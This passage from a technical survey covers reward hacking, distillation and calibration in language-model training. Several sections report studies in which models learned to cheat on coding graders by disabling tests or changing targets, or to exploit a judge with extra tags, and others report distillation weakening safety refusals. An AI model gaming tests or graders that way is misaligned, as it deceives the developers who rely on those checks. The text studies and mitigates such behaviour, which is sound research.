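When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. They then took the other six and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including some in which the teacher had cheated, which made up about 1.2% of the total.

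These models almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began. During training, the hacking rate peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer than 200 bad examples were therefore enough to start hacking in some models, as the second argument would predict, but not in all of them. In a follow-up with three small models and a fixed total of 2,000 examples, hacking began later when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were.

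The table shows how often two of the trained models hacked at two decoding temperatures.

| Model | Training | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Teacher data, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% | Disabling the test |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning alone | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changing the target |

Sharpening made the larger model cheat more often. It cheated on 85% of samples at a temperature of 1, and greedy decoding cut the share of samples without cheating by about three-quarters. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of decoding greedily is therefore a weak remedy, because the model still cheats on most samples.

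Khalifa and colleagues infer that training on teacher data before reinforcement learning concentrates a policy on one way of cheating, while reinforcement learning alone leaves it more spread out. The smaller model's results don't clearly support the second claim. If it cheated with probability 0.6 on every problem, greedy decoding would probably push the rate far above 60%. Instead, the rate stays steady across temperatures, which fits better with a model that nearly always cheats on about 60% of problems and almost never on the rest. The variation would then be between problems, and temperature would have little effect on it. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the teacher data.

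### Holding the policy back with a KL penalty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted the model's own test function. They compared standard GRPO with a version that had a stronger KL penalty (weight 0.05) and with their own method, persona-preserving regularisation. The table averages their results over four system prompts.

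| Method | Accuracy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Standard GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

The stronger penalty eliminated hacking but also removed about four-fifths of the accuracy gain. The exact fraction is uncertain because accuracy varied by several points between runs.

Persona-preserving regularisation trains the model under one system prompt and applies the KL penalty only to its responses under the default prompt, which has no added instructions. Reward hacking that spreads to the default prompt is therefore penalised, but the policy can still change freely under the training prompt. Hacking also nearly vanished under the training prompt, where no penalty applied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the exploit rarer across prompts, so reinforcement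 learning samples and reinforces it less often.

A supervised experiment supports this explanation. When the training examples demonstrated hacking directly, a similar penalty cut hacking under other prompts from about 70% to 11%, but the rate under the training prompt was 74% with the penalty and 69% without it. Because the model did not have to discover the exploit, making it rarer under other prompts did not reduce hacking under the training prompt.

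The ordinary KL penalty may also have worked by keeping training from finding the exploit. If passing the grader earns one point more than failing and β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of passing are e^20, or about 485 million, times the starting model's. An exploit that began with a probability of one in a million would still make up nearly all responses on problems the model can't solve honestly. If the reward scale was similar, a hacking rate of zero means that training hadn't found the exploit, and a longer run might still find it.

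### Steering away from sharp reward peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move far from the reference model but try to control where it goes. They argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model's weights change the reward a lot. If J is the average proxy reward, their method maximises

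J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flatter regions, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school maths problems, with either a language model or a fixed rule judging the answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Judge and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
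|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty helped most with the language-model judge, which an unregularised policy learned to exploit by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. It also did better than the KL penalty when a learned reward model scored general chat responses. With a three-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference answers was 59.2% with the gradient penalty and 52.8% with the KL penalty.

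A policy can be in a flat region of the reward without being broad. If a policy cheats with probability p and otherwise answers honestly, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two options' scores is p(1 − p) times their difference in reward. This is zero when the policy never cheats or always cheats. The penalty therefore can't move a policy that always cheats, and has to steer training away from the exploit before then. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect peaks, though they didn't see this happen.

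### Finding exploits before training does

Developers can also correct the proxy before they train against it. They often have a cheap judge and can afford a few expert labels. If they collect those labels on the model's ordinary responses, they will mostly miss the rare ones that the judge overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a way to find the responses that training might make common.

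For each response x, the method considers a range of plausible corrections f to the judge's scores. It finds the highest probability that x could have under any of the resulting KL optima π_f, then rescales:

ρ*(x) ∝ max over f of π_f(x).

A developer can train a trial policy against the current judge and sample from it, giving extra weight to its less likely responses. Experts label these samples, and the developer corrects the judge and then trains the final policy. This involves the broad exploration that the second argument identifies as a risk, but the developer can fix the reward errors it reveals before the final policy learns to exploit them.

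Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions where a user had stated a wrong belief. The model could choose only the correct answer or the user's. It initially chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%.

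In another experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge overrated notes that contained invented vital signs. With a correction based on eight labelled ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. With a correction based on eight envelope samples instead, the share fell to 1.0%.

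The method's guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's scores, which developers usually can't verify. In the clinical test, a stronger language model stood in for physicians to provide the true reward. It rated the notes at 0.658 after envelope sampling and training, compared with 0.651 before any training and 0.563 after training with labels from ordinary notes. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the damage of training against the flawed judge.

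## What distillation does to the spread of answers and to safety training

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, so the student has no proxy reward to hack. It can still learn to cheat by copying a teacher that cheats, as some of the models trained on o4-mini's solutions did. Whether the student's distribution ends up sharper or broader depends on the teacher's distribution and on how the loss measures the difference between the two.

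### Four procedures and their targets

In the simplest procedure, the teacher writes responses and the student trains to make them more likely. This works even when the teacher is a commercial model that hides its token probabilities. If developers can see those probabilities, they can train the student to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position, which carries more information than the one token the teacher sampled. On-policy distillation usually matches probabilities too, but on responses that the student writes, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. A model can also learn from itself by drawing n responses to each prompt and training on the one with the highest score. It then gets some of the benefit of best-of-n selection while generating only one response per prompt.

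| Procedure | Target | Usual effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating sampled responses | The teacher's distribution | Broader than the teacher, often sharper than before training |
| Matching token probabilities | The teacher's next-token distributions | Broader than the teacher with forward KL, usually sharper with reverse KL |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's next-token distributions on the student's text | Usually sharper, because trainers usually choose reverse KL |
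| Imitating its own best-of-n output | The reference distribution tilted towards high scores | Usually sharper than the reference model |

The effect of imitating best-of-n output compounds over rounds. If four responses are each the best of four, the best among them is the best of 16. A model that learned its best-of-4 distribution exactly, twice in a row, would match best-of-16 selection from the original model, and five rounds would match n = 1,024. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, five rounds of best-of-4 would make 64% of responses flawed. In practice, student models copy imperfectly, and a developer could correct the reward model between rounds.

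As with reward training, entropy can rise before it falls. If a model refuses 10% of the time and refusals score higher than other answers, one exact round of best-of-4 raises the refusal rate to 34% and the entropy from 0.47 to 0.93 bits. A second round raises the refusal rate to 81% and lowers the entropy to 0.69 bits.

### Forward and reverse KL

The loss can measure KL divergence in either direction:

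- forward KL: Σ teacher × log(teacher/student)
- reverse KL: Σ student × log(student/teacher)

Training a student on responses sampled from the teacher amounts to minimising forward KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL lets it settle on one thing the teacher does often and ignore the rest.

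Suppose responses to a borderline request lie on a scale where negative numbers are refusals and positive numbers are help. The teacher's responses form two normally distributed clusters, with 60% centred on −3 and 40% on +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The student can represent only a single normal distribution. Minimising forward KL gives the student the teacher's overall mean of −0.6 and standard deviation of 3.1. Minimising reverse KL puts the student almost exactly on the cluster at −3.

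| Model | Entropy (nats) | Responses between −1 and 1 | Responses above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.09 | 2% | 40% |
| Student, forward KL | 2.55 | 25% | 42% |
| Student, reverse KL | 1.42 | 2% | 0.1% |

The forward-KL student keeps roughly the teacher's balance between refusing and helping, but a quarter of its responses are half-answers that the teacher almost never gives. The reverse-KL student gives responses that the teacher would give, but it always refuses. If the teacher had helped 60% of the time, the reverse-KL student would always have helped instead.

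Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, replaced this textbook example with a small model that predicts tokens. They proved that once forward-KL training has converged,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher ‖ student),

averaged over the training text. At the optimum, multiplying all the student's token scores by a common factor, as a change of temperature does, can't reduce the loss any further. This condition makes the student's entropy equal to its average loss on the teacher's tokens, which is the right-hand side of the equation.

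The open OLMo 2 models fit this prediction closely. After both pretraining and fine-tuning, their entropy matched their loss on their most recent training data. Fine-tuning also lowered their entropy, because the fine-tuning data was narrow. Imitation can therefore make a student's output distribution narrower than it was before but still broader than its teacher's.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In the small model, it usually made the student sharper than the teacher, but it made the student broader than the teacher when the student had too much to learn or the teacher's distribution was very broad.

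Zucchet and Linderman also tested why on-policy distillation tends to sharpen. They distilled three larger Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems, separately varying the direction of the KL divergence and whether the student wrote the text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in both cases. Having the student write the text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as switching from reverse to forward KL. They ran each setting only once, so these sizes are rough, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers. A developer could therefore train on the student's own text and avoid much of the narrowing by choosing a different divergence.

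### Why self-distillation can lose variety

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but with a correct solution added to its prompt. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher gives feedback on every token of the attempt.

Let π₀ be the original model and d a randomly chosen correct demonstration. The student looks for the policy π that minimises

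average over d of KL(π ‖ π₀(· | d)) + β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Both terms contain log π, with a combined weight of 1 + β. Gathering them as in the derivation of the KL optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(s(y)/(1 + β)),

where s(y) is the average over d of log(π₀(y | d)/π₀(y)), or how much seeing a demonstration raises the probability of response y. In ordinary KL-regularised training, the reward takes the place of s, so correct answers with equal rewards keep their ratio from the reference model. But two correct answers can have different values of s, and the one that resembles more of the demonstrations gains.

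Suppose a model finds a common solution three times as often as a rare one, the demonstrations have the same 3:1 ratio, and seeing a demonstration of either solution triples the model's odds of producing it rather than the other. With β = 0, the optimum has a ratio of 5.2:1. If the new model then becomes the teacher and supplies the demonstrations, the next optimum has a ratio of about 11:1. Demonstrating both equally often would have kept the ratio at 3:1.

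Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on four sets of science questions. The table shows the average percentage of questions solved.

| Model and method | One attempt | At least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

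Giving the self-distilled models fifteen extra attempts raised their score by only about six points, so they must have solved most questions either nearly every time or never. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, so the harm here is the loss of variety. Measuring token-level entropy would not have revealed this loss, because the self-distilled models had higher token-level entropy on these questions than the GRPO models.

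Unequal demonstrations can't fully explain the lost variety. In a path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues supplied varied demonstrations from other models, and the students still used few kinds of route. The training loss may be partly responsible. When Zucchet and Linderman self-distilled Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed with reverse KL but held steady with an even mixture of forward and reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest version of the student instead of a slowly updated average. Repeating the path-finding experiment with the same demonstrations but a different divergence, and counting the kinds of route, would show how much of the lost variety is due to the divergence.

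### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using about 11,400 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from the dataset's own answers and half from forward KL to the teacher.

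They formatted the instructions either as plain text or with a chat template, which adds markers that separate a user's turns from the model's. They then tested every student with the chat template. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the students answered on two tests.

| Student and test | Before | Plain text, forward KL | Chat template, forward KL | Chat template, reverse KL |
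|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 29.4 |

Training with the chat template made the damage worse in every row, though it also improved the students' ordinary answers more. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to link refusing with the chat markers, and that thousands of harmless examples in the same format weaken this link. The students' activations fit this explanation. In the original Gemma model, one direction in the activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This direction was almost unchanged after plain-text training, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original,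 but the similarity was 0.53 after chat-template training.

The paper attributes the damage mainly to the student's template, but its results suggest that the damage depends on both models using the chat template. The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate rose by 2.3 points when only the student used the template, by 0.9 when only the teacher did, and by 35.3 when both did.

The reverse-KL column is the closest thing to a test of whether a change in spread caused the harm, because the instructions and the teacher are the same as for forward KL. Reverse KL gave lower rates than forward KL in all six rows, but every rate was still above its starting point. The direction of the divergence therefore seems to explain some of the harm for Llama and Gemma, but very little for Qwen. Budathoki and colleagues didn't measure the students' spread, so reverse KL may have helped for some other reason.

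A more direct test would be to raise the original student's temperature until its entropy on harmless prompts matches the distilled student's. If the original student then answers as many harmful requests as the distilled one, broadening alone could explain the harm. Another check would be to run the distilled student with greedy decoding. If distillation only broadened its output distribution, it should again refuse most of the requests it used to refuse.

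### Distilling the refusals themselves

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer refusals directly. They trained three student models to imitate the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of these test prompts that drew an unsafe response.

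| Student | Before | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

All three students became less safe when they trained on every o1-mini response, although Llama's change was not statistically significant. An AI judge classed about a third of the responses as borderline, meaning they were safe but engaged with a sensitive subject, such as controversial history or a risky role-play. A small student could learn to engage with these subjects without learning the judgement that kept o1-mini's responses safe. When Zhang and colleagues trained the students on only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before distillation, and Gemma still became less safe, but by less than half as much.

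The loss was the same in both versions, so the choice of training responses matters. But the simple refusals were probably more alike than the full set, and there were fewer of them, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of spread. A cleaner comparison would train two students on the same number of simple refusals to the same prompts, with one stock wording for the first student and many wordings for the second.

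In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model s1.1-7B rewrite safety training examples in its own words, aiming to keep their meaning, and then trained it on the results. With one set of short refusals, training raised the model's safety score from 38.3% to 99.5% using the original examples and to 96.3% using the rewritten ones. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the originals, but only to 48.7% with the rewritten examples. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to cause much of the damage to other abilities, though on another dataset rewriting recovered only 3.4 points.

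Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, transferred refusals with little of this damage. They created the teacher by adding a refusal direction to the student's activations, similar to the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma. This teacher refuses almost everything, including 95–100% of 805 harmless requests. The student then wrote responses to 100 harmful prompts. They used reverse KL to train it towards the teacher on only 50 tokens, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", which they chose because the added direction made them much more likely.

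With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The four students refused 1–4% of the harmless requests, at most two percentage points more than before, probably because they trained only on harmful prompts and so their training data didn't include the teacher's refusals of harmless ones. Limiting the loss to 50 tokens also protected their maths and coding scores.

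| Study | Training data | Loss | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues | 11,400 harmless instructions | Dataset answers plus KL to the teacher | Mostly rose |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28,000 harmful prompts with o1-mini's responses | Imitation of the responses | Rose, but fell for two students with simple refusals |
| Li and colleagues | 100 harmful prompts with the student's responses | Reverse KL on 50 tokens | Fell |

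Llama-3.2-3B became less safe in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment and safer in Li and colleagues', so the choice of student can't explain the contrast. The experiments used different data and different losses, and nobody has varied the two independently. Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL suits refusals because it concentrates the student's output on one clear response. They also ran a version with forward KL, but report only its maths and coding scores. Testing that version on harmful requests would show whether the direction of the KL divergence affects safety.

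### Hidden traits

A student can also pick up traits that its training data doesn't visibly contain, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard demonstration, a teacher prompted to love cats writes number sequences, and a student trained on the numbers comes to prefer cats too. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. Researchers disagree about how robust it is. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as apparently brittle, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which it survived faithful paraphrasing of the data.

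*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher's lost safety reaches a student. The researchers weakened refusals in two teachers by subtracting a refusal direction from the models' activations, then had these teachers answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Each student started from the same model as its teacher and trained on these answers, while a control student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers. The transfer ratio is the student's increase in harmful answers over the control student, divided by the teacher's increase.

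At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so the student's increase over the control was 0.61 times the teacher's increase. For Llama-2-7B, this ratio was 0.32 at the strongest setting and 0.25 at the next strongest, but almost nothing transferred at the three mildest. When the Llama teacher answered 45% of harmful requests, its student answered only 5%. König and colleagues removed only repetitive or failed responses from the training data, so some of the transfer may have come from visible features, such as fewer warnings.

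The spread of the teachers' answers can't have caused this harm, because every teacher used greedy decoding and so each dataset contained one answer per prompt. The students' output distributions could still have broadened during training. But if refusing is a single choice, broadening can't raise the chance of a harmful answer above 50% on any prompt that the student usually refuses, so the average could rise from 6% to 53% at most. The Qwen student's 60% suggests that probability moved towards complying, although with only 100 test prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 69%. The experiment also needs the control that König and colleagues recommend, which changes the teacher's activations by the same amount in a random direction. If students of that teacher became just as unsafe, the cause would be general disruption rather than the missing refusals.

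Other experiments suggest that students move in a specific direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when researchers modify a teacher's activations, students trained on its text learn that change. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far a student could drift along the direction of the unwanted trait during training. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

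## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

A student model can copy its teacher's confidence along with its answers, even if it is wrong far more often than the teacher, which makes its confidence a poor guide to whether it is right. People and programs use a model's confidence to decide when to trust it and when to bring in a person or a stronger model, so this miscalibration can matter for safety.

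Researchers measure confidence in three ways:

- Token probability is the probability that the model gives to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of a single token, such as "B".
- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes, such as "Confidence: 0.85".

These measures can differ widely for the same question. A model might reason its way to B in six of ten samples and to C in the other four, yet give the final letter a probability of 0.99 and write "90% confident" every time. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the first two measures directly, but it affects stated confidence only by making the model write its most likely number more often.

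### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (bin's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%), and 55% confident on the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

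A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not help to find mistakes. This model is right 72% of the time, so if it had reported 72% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

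ECE can also improve simply because accuracy improves. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so any gain in accuracy lowers its ECE, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### How sharpening can raise accuracy and harm calibration

Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, giving one a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the more probable answer is right 70% of the time. In the table, confidence is the probability the policy assigns to the answer it returns.

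| Sampling | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Greedy | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |

Sharpening improves accuracy because the model picks the better answer more often. Confidence rises faster than accuracy because sharpening adds no knowledge about which answer is right.

A developer who sharpens only at sampling time can avoid the loss by returning the greedy answer and reporting its original probability of 0.7. This gives the highest accuracy in the table and an ECE of zero. Sharpening through training overwrites the original probabilities, so the developer would need to keep the old model to report them.

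### When all the samples agree

Agreement between samples can't separate right answers from wrong ones when every sample gives the same answer. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were similar enough to be grouped together. Agreement is 100% on all of these questions, so its AUROC there is necessarily 0.5, which is chance level. The average entropy of the model's next-token distributions did slightly better, at 0.603.

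More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives a different answer 7% of the time, ten samples will all match about half the time, but a hundred would almost certainly reveal the disagreement. Raising the temperature helped little in Liu's tests. All the answers fell into a single group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and for 38% at 1.5.

The size of the problem depends on the model and on how the researcher groups answers. Liu found that all the answers to a question fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the aligned version. The figure was 5.5% for an aligned Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. Grouping answers by numerical representations of their meaning instead of by shared word pairs raised the 40% figure to 79%.

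Disagreement between samples can also be a misleading sign of error. Semantic entropy, a common measure of disagreement, groups samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that semantic entropy can be high when every answer is acceptable, and low when most samples repeat the same nonsense. For example, a model asked to name a French city could give ten different correct answers.

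### Why a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence

Suppose that on a set of questions that a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If the policy answers A with probability q, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the policy to answer A every time. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers instead minimises −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. Both methods use the same facts, but only supervised fine-tuning has a calibrated policy as its optimum.

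Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their argument shows only that such an optimal policy exists. A policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward, so it is also optimal.

The reward also ignores stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model knew it or guessed, and that admitting ignorance earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never earns less than admitting ignorance.

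### What reinforcement learning did to confidence

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition problems. They report ECE and positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows averages over the five sets.

| Model | Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
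| Before training | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Before training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The paper emphasises the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362, but ordinary ECE fell, and both measures fell for stated confidence. The PCE figures are also hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, PCE leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so it could not exceed ECE if both used the same bins. The fall in AUROC is clearer evidence of harm, because it occurred for both kinds of confidence and higher accuracy doesn't automatically cause it. It means that confidence was less useful after training for telling right answers from wrong ones.

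In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw the same decline when they compared right and wrong responses to the same question. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is lower when a response's tokens are more likely on average. As GRPO training raised accuracy, it made both right and wrong responses more probable, and confidence ranked right responses above wrong ones less reliably. By the end of training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had a ranking score of 0.54 on one competition test, close to chance.

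They attribute this to GRPO comparing rewards within a group without accounting for how confident the model already was. It gives equal weight to a pair of responses that the model already ranks correctly and a pair in which the wrong response is more likely. Improving the ranking requires more weight on the second pair.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples per task. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and judging whether a user's prompt was safe. Confidence was the probability of the token that gives the decision. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE for Qwen3-8B, both in percent.

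| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE on every test, including OpenBookQA and XSTest, which supplied no training data. GRPO did not worsen calibration by this measure. The original model's confidence was already close to 100% on almost every question, and GRPO raised accuracy while leaving confidence about the same.

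To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses per training question from the original models. In 95% to nearly 100% of these responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to strengthen. Even if there had been more, a reward based only on correctness would not have favoured them over equally correct responses with extreme confidence.

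A second experiment suggests that the certainty comes from the preceding reasoning. When the model's reasoning on a question was replaced with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision, the model switched to the new decision 92–100% of the time and was again almost certain. The final token seems to reflect the conclusion of the reasoning, not how likely that conclusion is to be true. Any remaining uncertainty would have to appear as different reasoning in different samples, which agreement measures.

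This also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models answered with a single token, without reasoning first, so their token probabilities could still reflect doubt about the question. Some of their advantage may come from skipping the reasoning rather than from the training objective.

### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher's prompt often includes extra information, such as a correct solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied this method on responses that end with a stated confidence. A confidence near 1 is reasonable for a teacher whose prompt includes the solution. The student learns to state the same confidence, but when people use it, its prompt contains only the question. If it solves 40% of such questions, its stated confidence should be 0.4.

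Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons when Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct were distilled on science questions and on tool use, using two distillation methods. With one method, Qwen's confidence on tool use reached 0.996, although it was right only 67.6% of the time. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had strictly higher confidence only 8.5% of the time, down from 39.6%, mainly because many answers had the same confidence.

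The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight of the paper's comparisons, although the paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse. On science questions, for example, Qwen's average confidence rose from 90% to 97% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. The student was still far too confident after distillation, but less so than before.

Their repair, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), takes the confidence target from the student's own results:

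1. The student answers a question several times without the extra information, and a program checks the answers.
2. The trainer computes the share that are right, such as 3 out of 8, or 0.375.
3. The trainer writes this number over the confidence in the student's response and in the teacher's prompt.
4. Distillation proceeds as usual, so the student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher.

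For Qwen on tool use, this lowered average confidence from 0.996 to 0.699, close to the new accuracy of 0.706. ECE fell less, from 0.321 to 0.228, because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others partly cancel in the average. When Zhang and colleagues trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, ECE was 0.358 with the repair and 0.599 without it, so some of the benefit carried over to a new subject.

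The target is the same for every response to a question, so the student learns which questions are hard but not which of its responses to a question are wrong. Ma and colleagues found a similar limit in their method, which combines the success rate on a question with whether the particular response was right. Using the success rate alone raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209.

### Temperature scaling

The easiest way to fix miscalibration is temperature scaling, which doesn't change the model's weights. A developer chooses one temperature that makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy on a set of labelled questions, then uses that temperature to report confidence. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy with greedy decoding doesn't change. The developer can still sample answers at the usual temperature.

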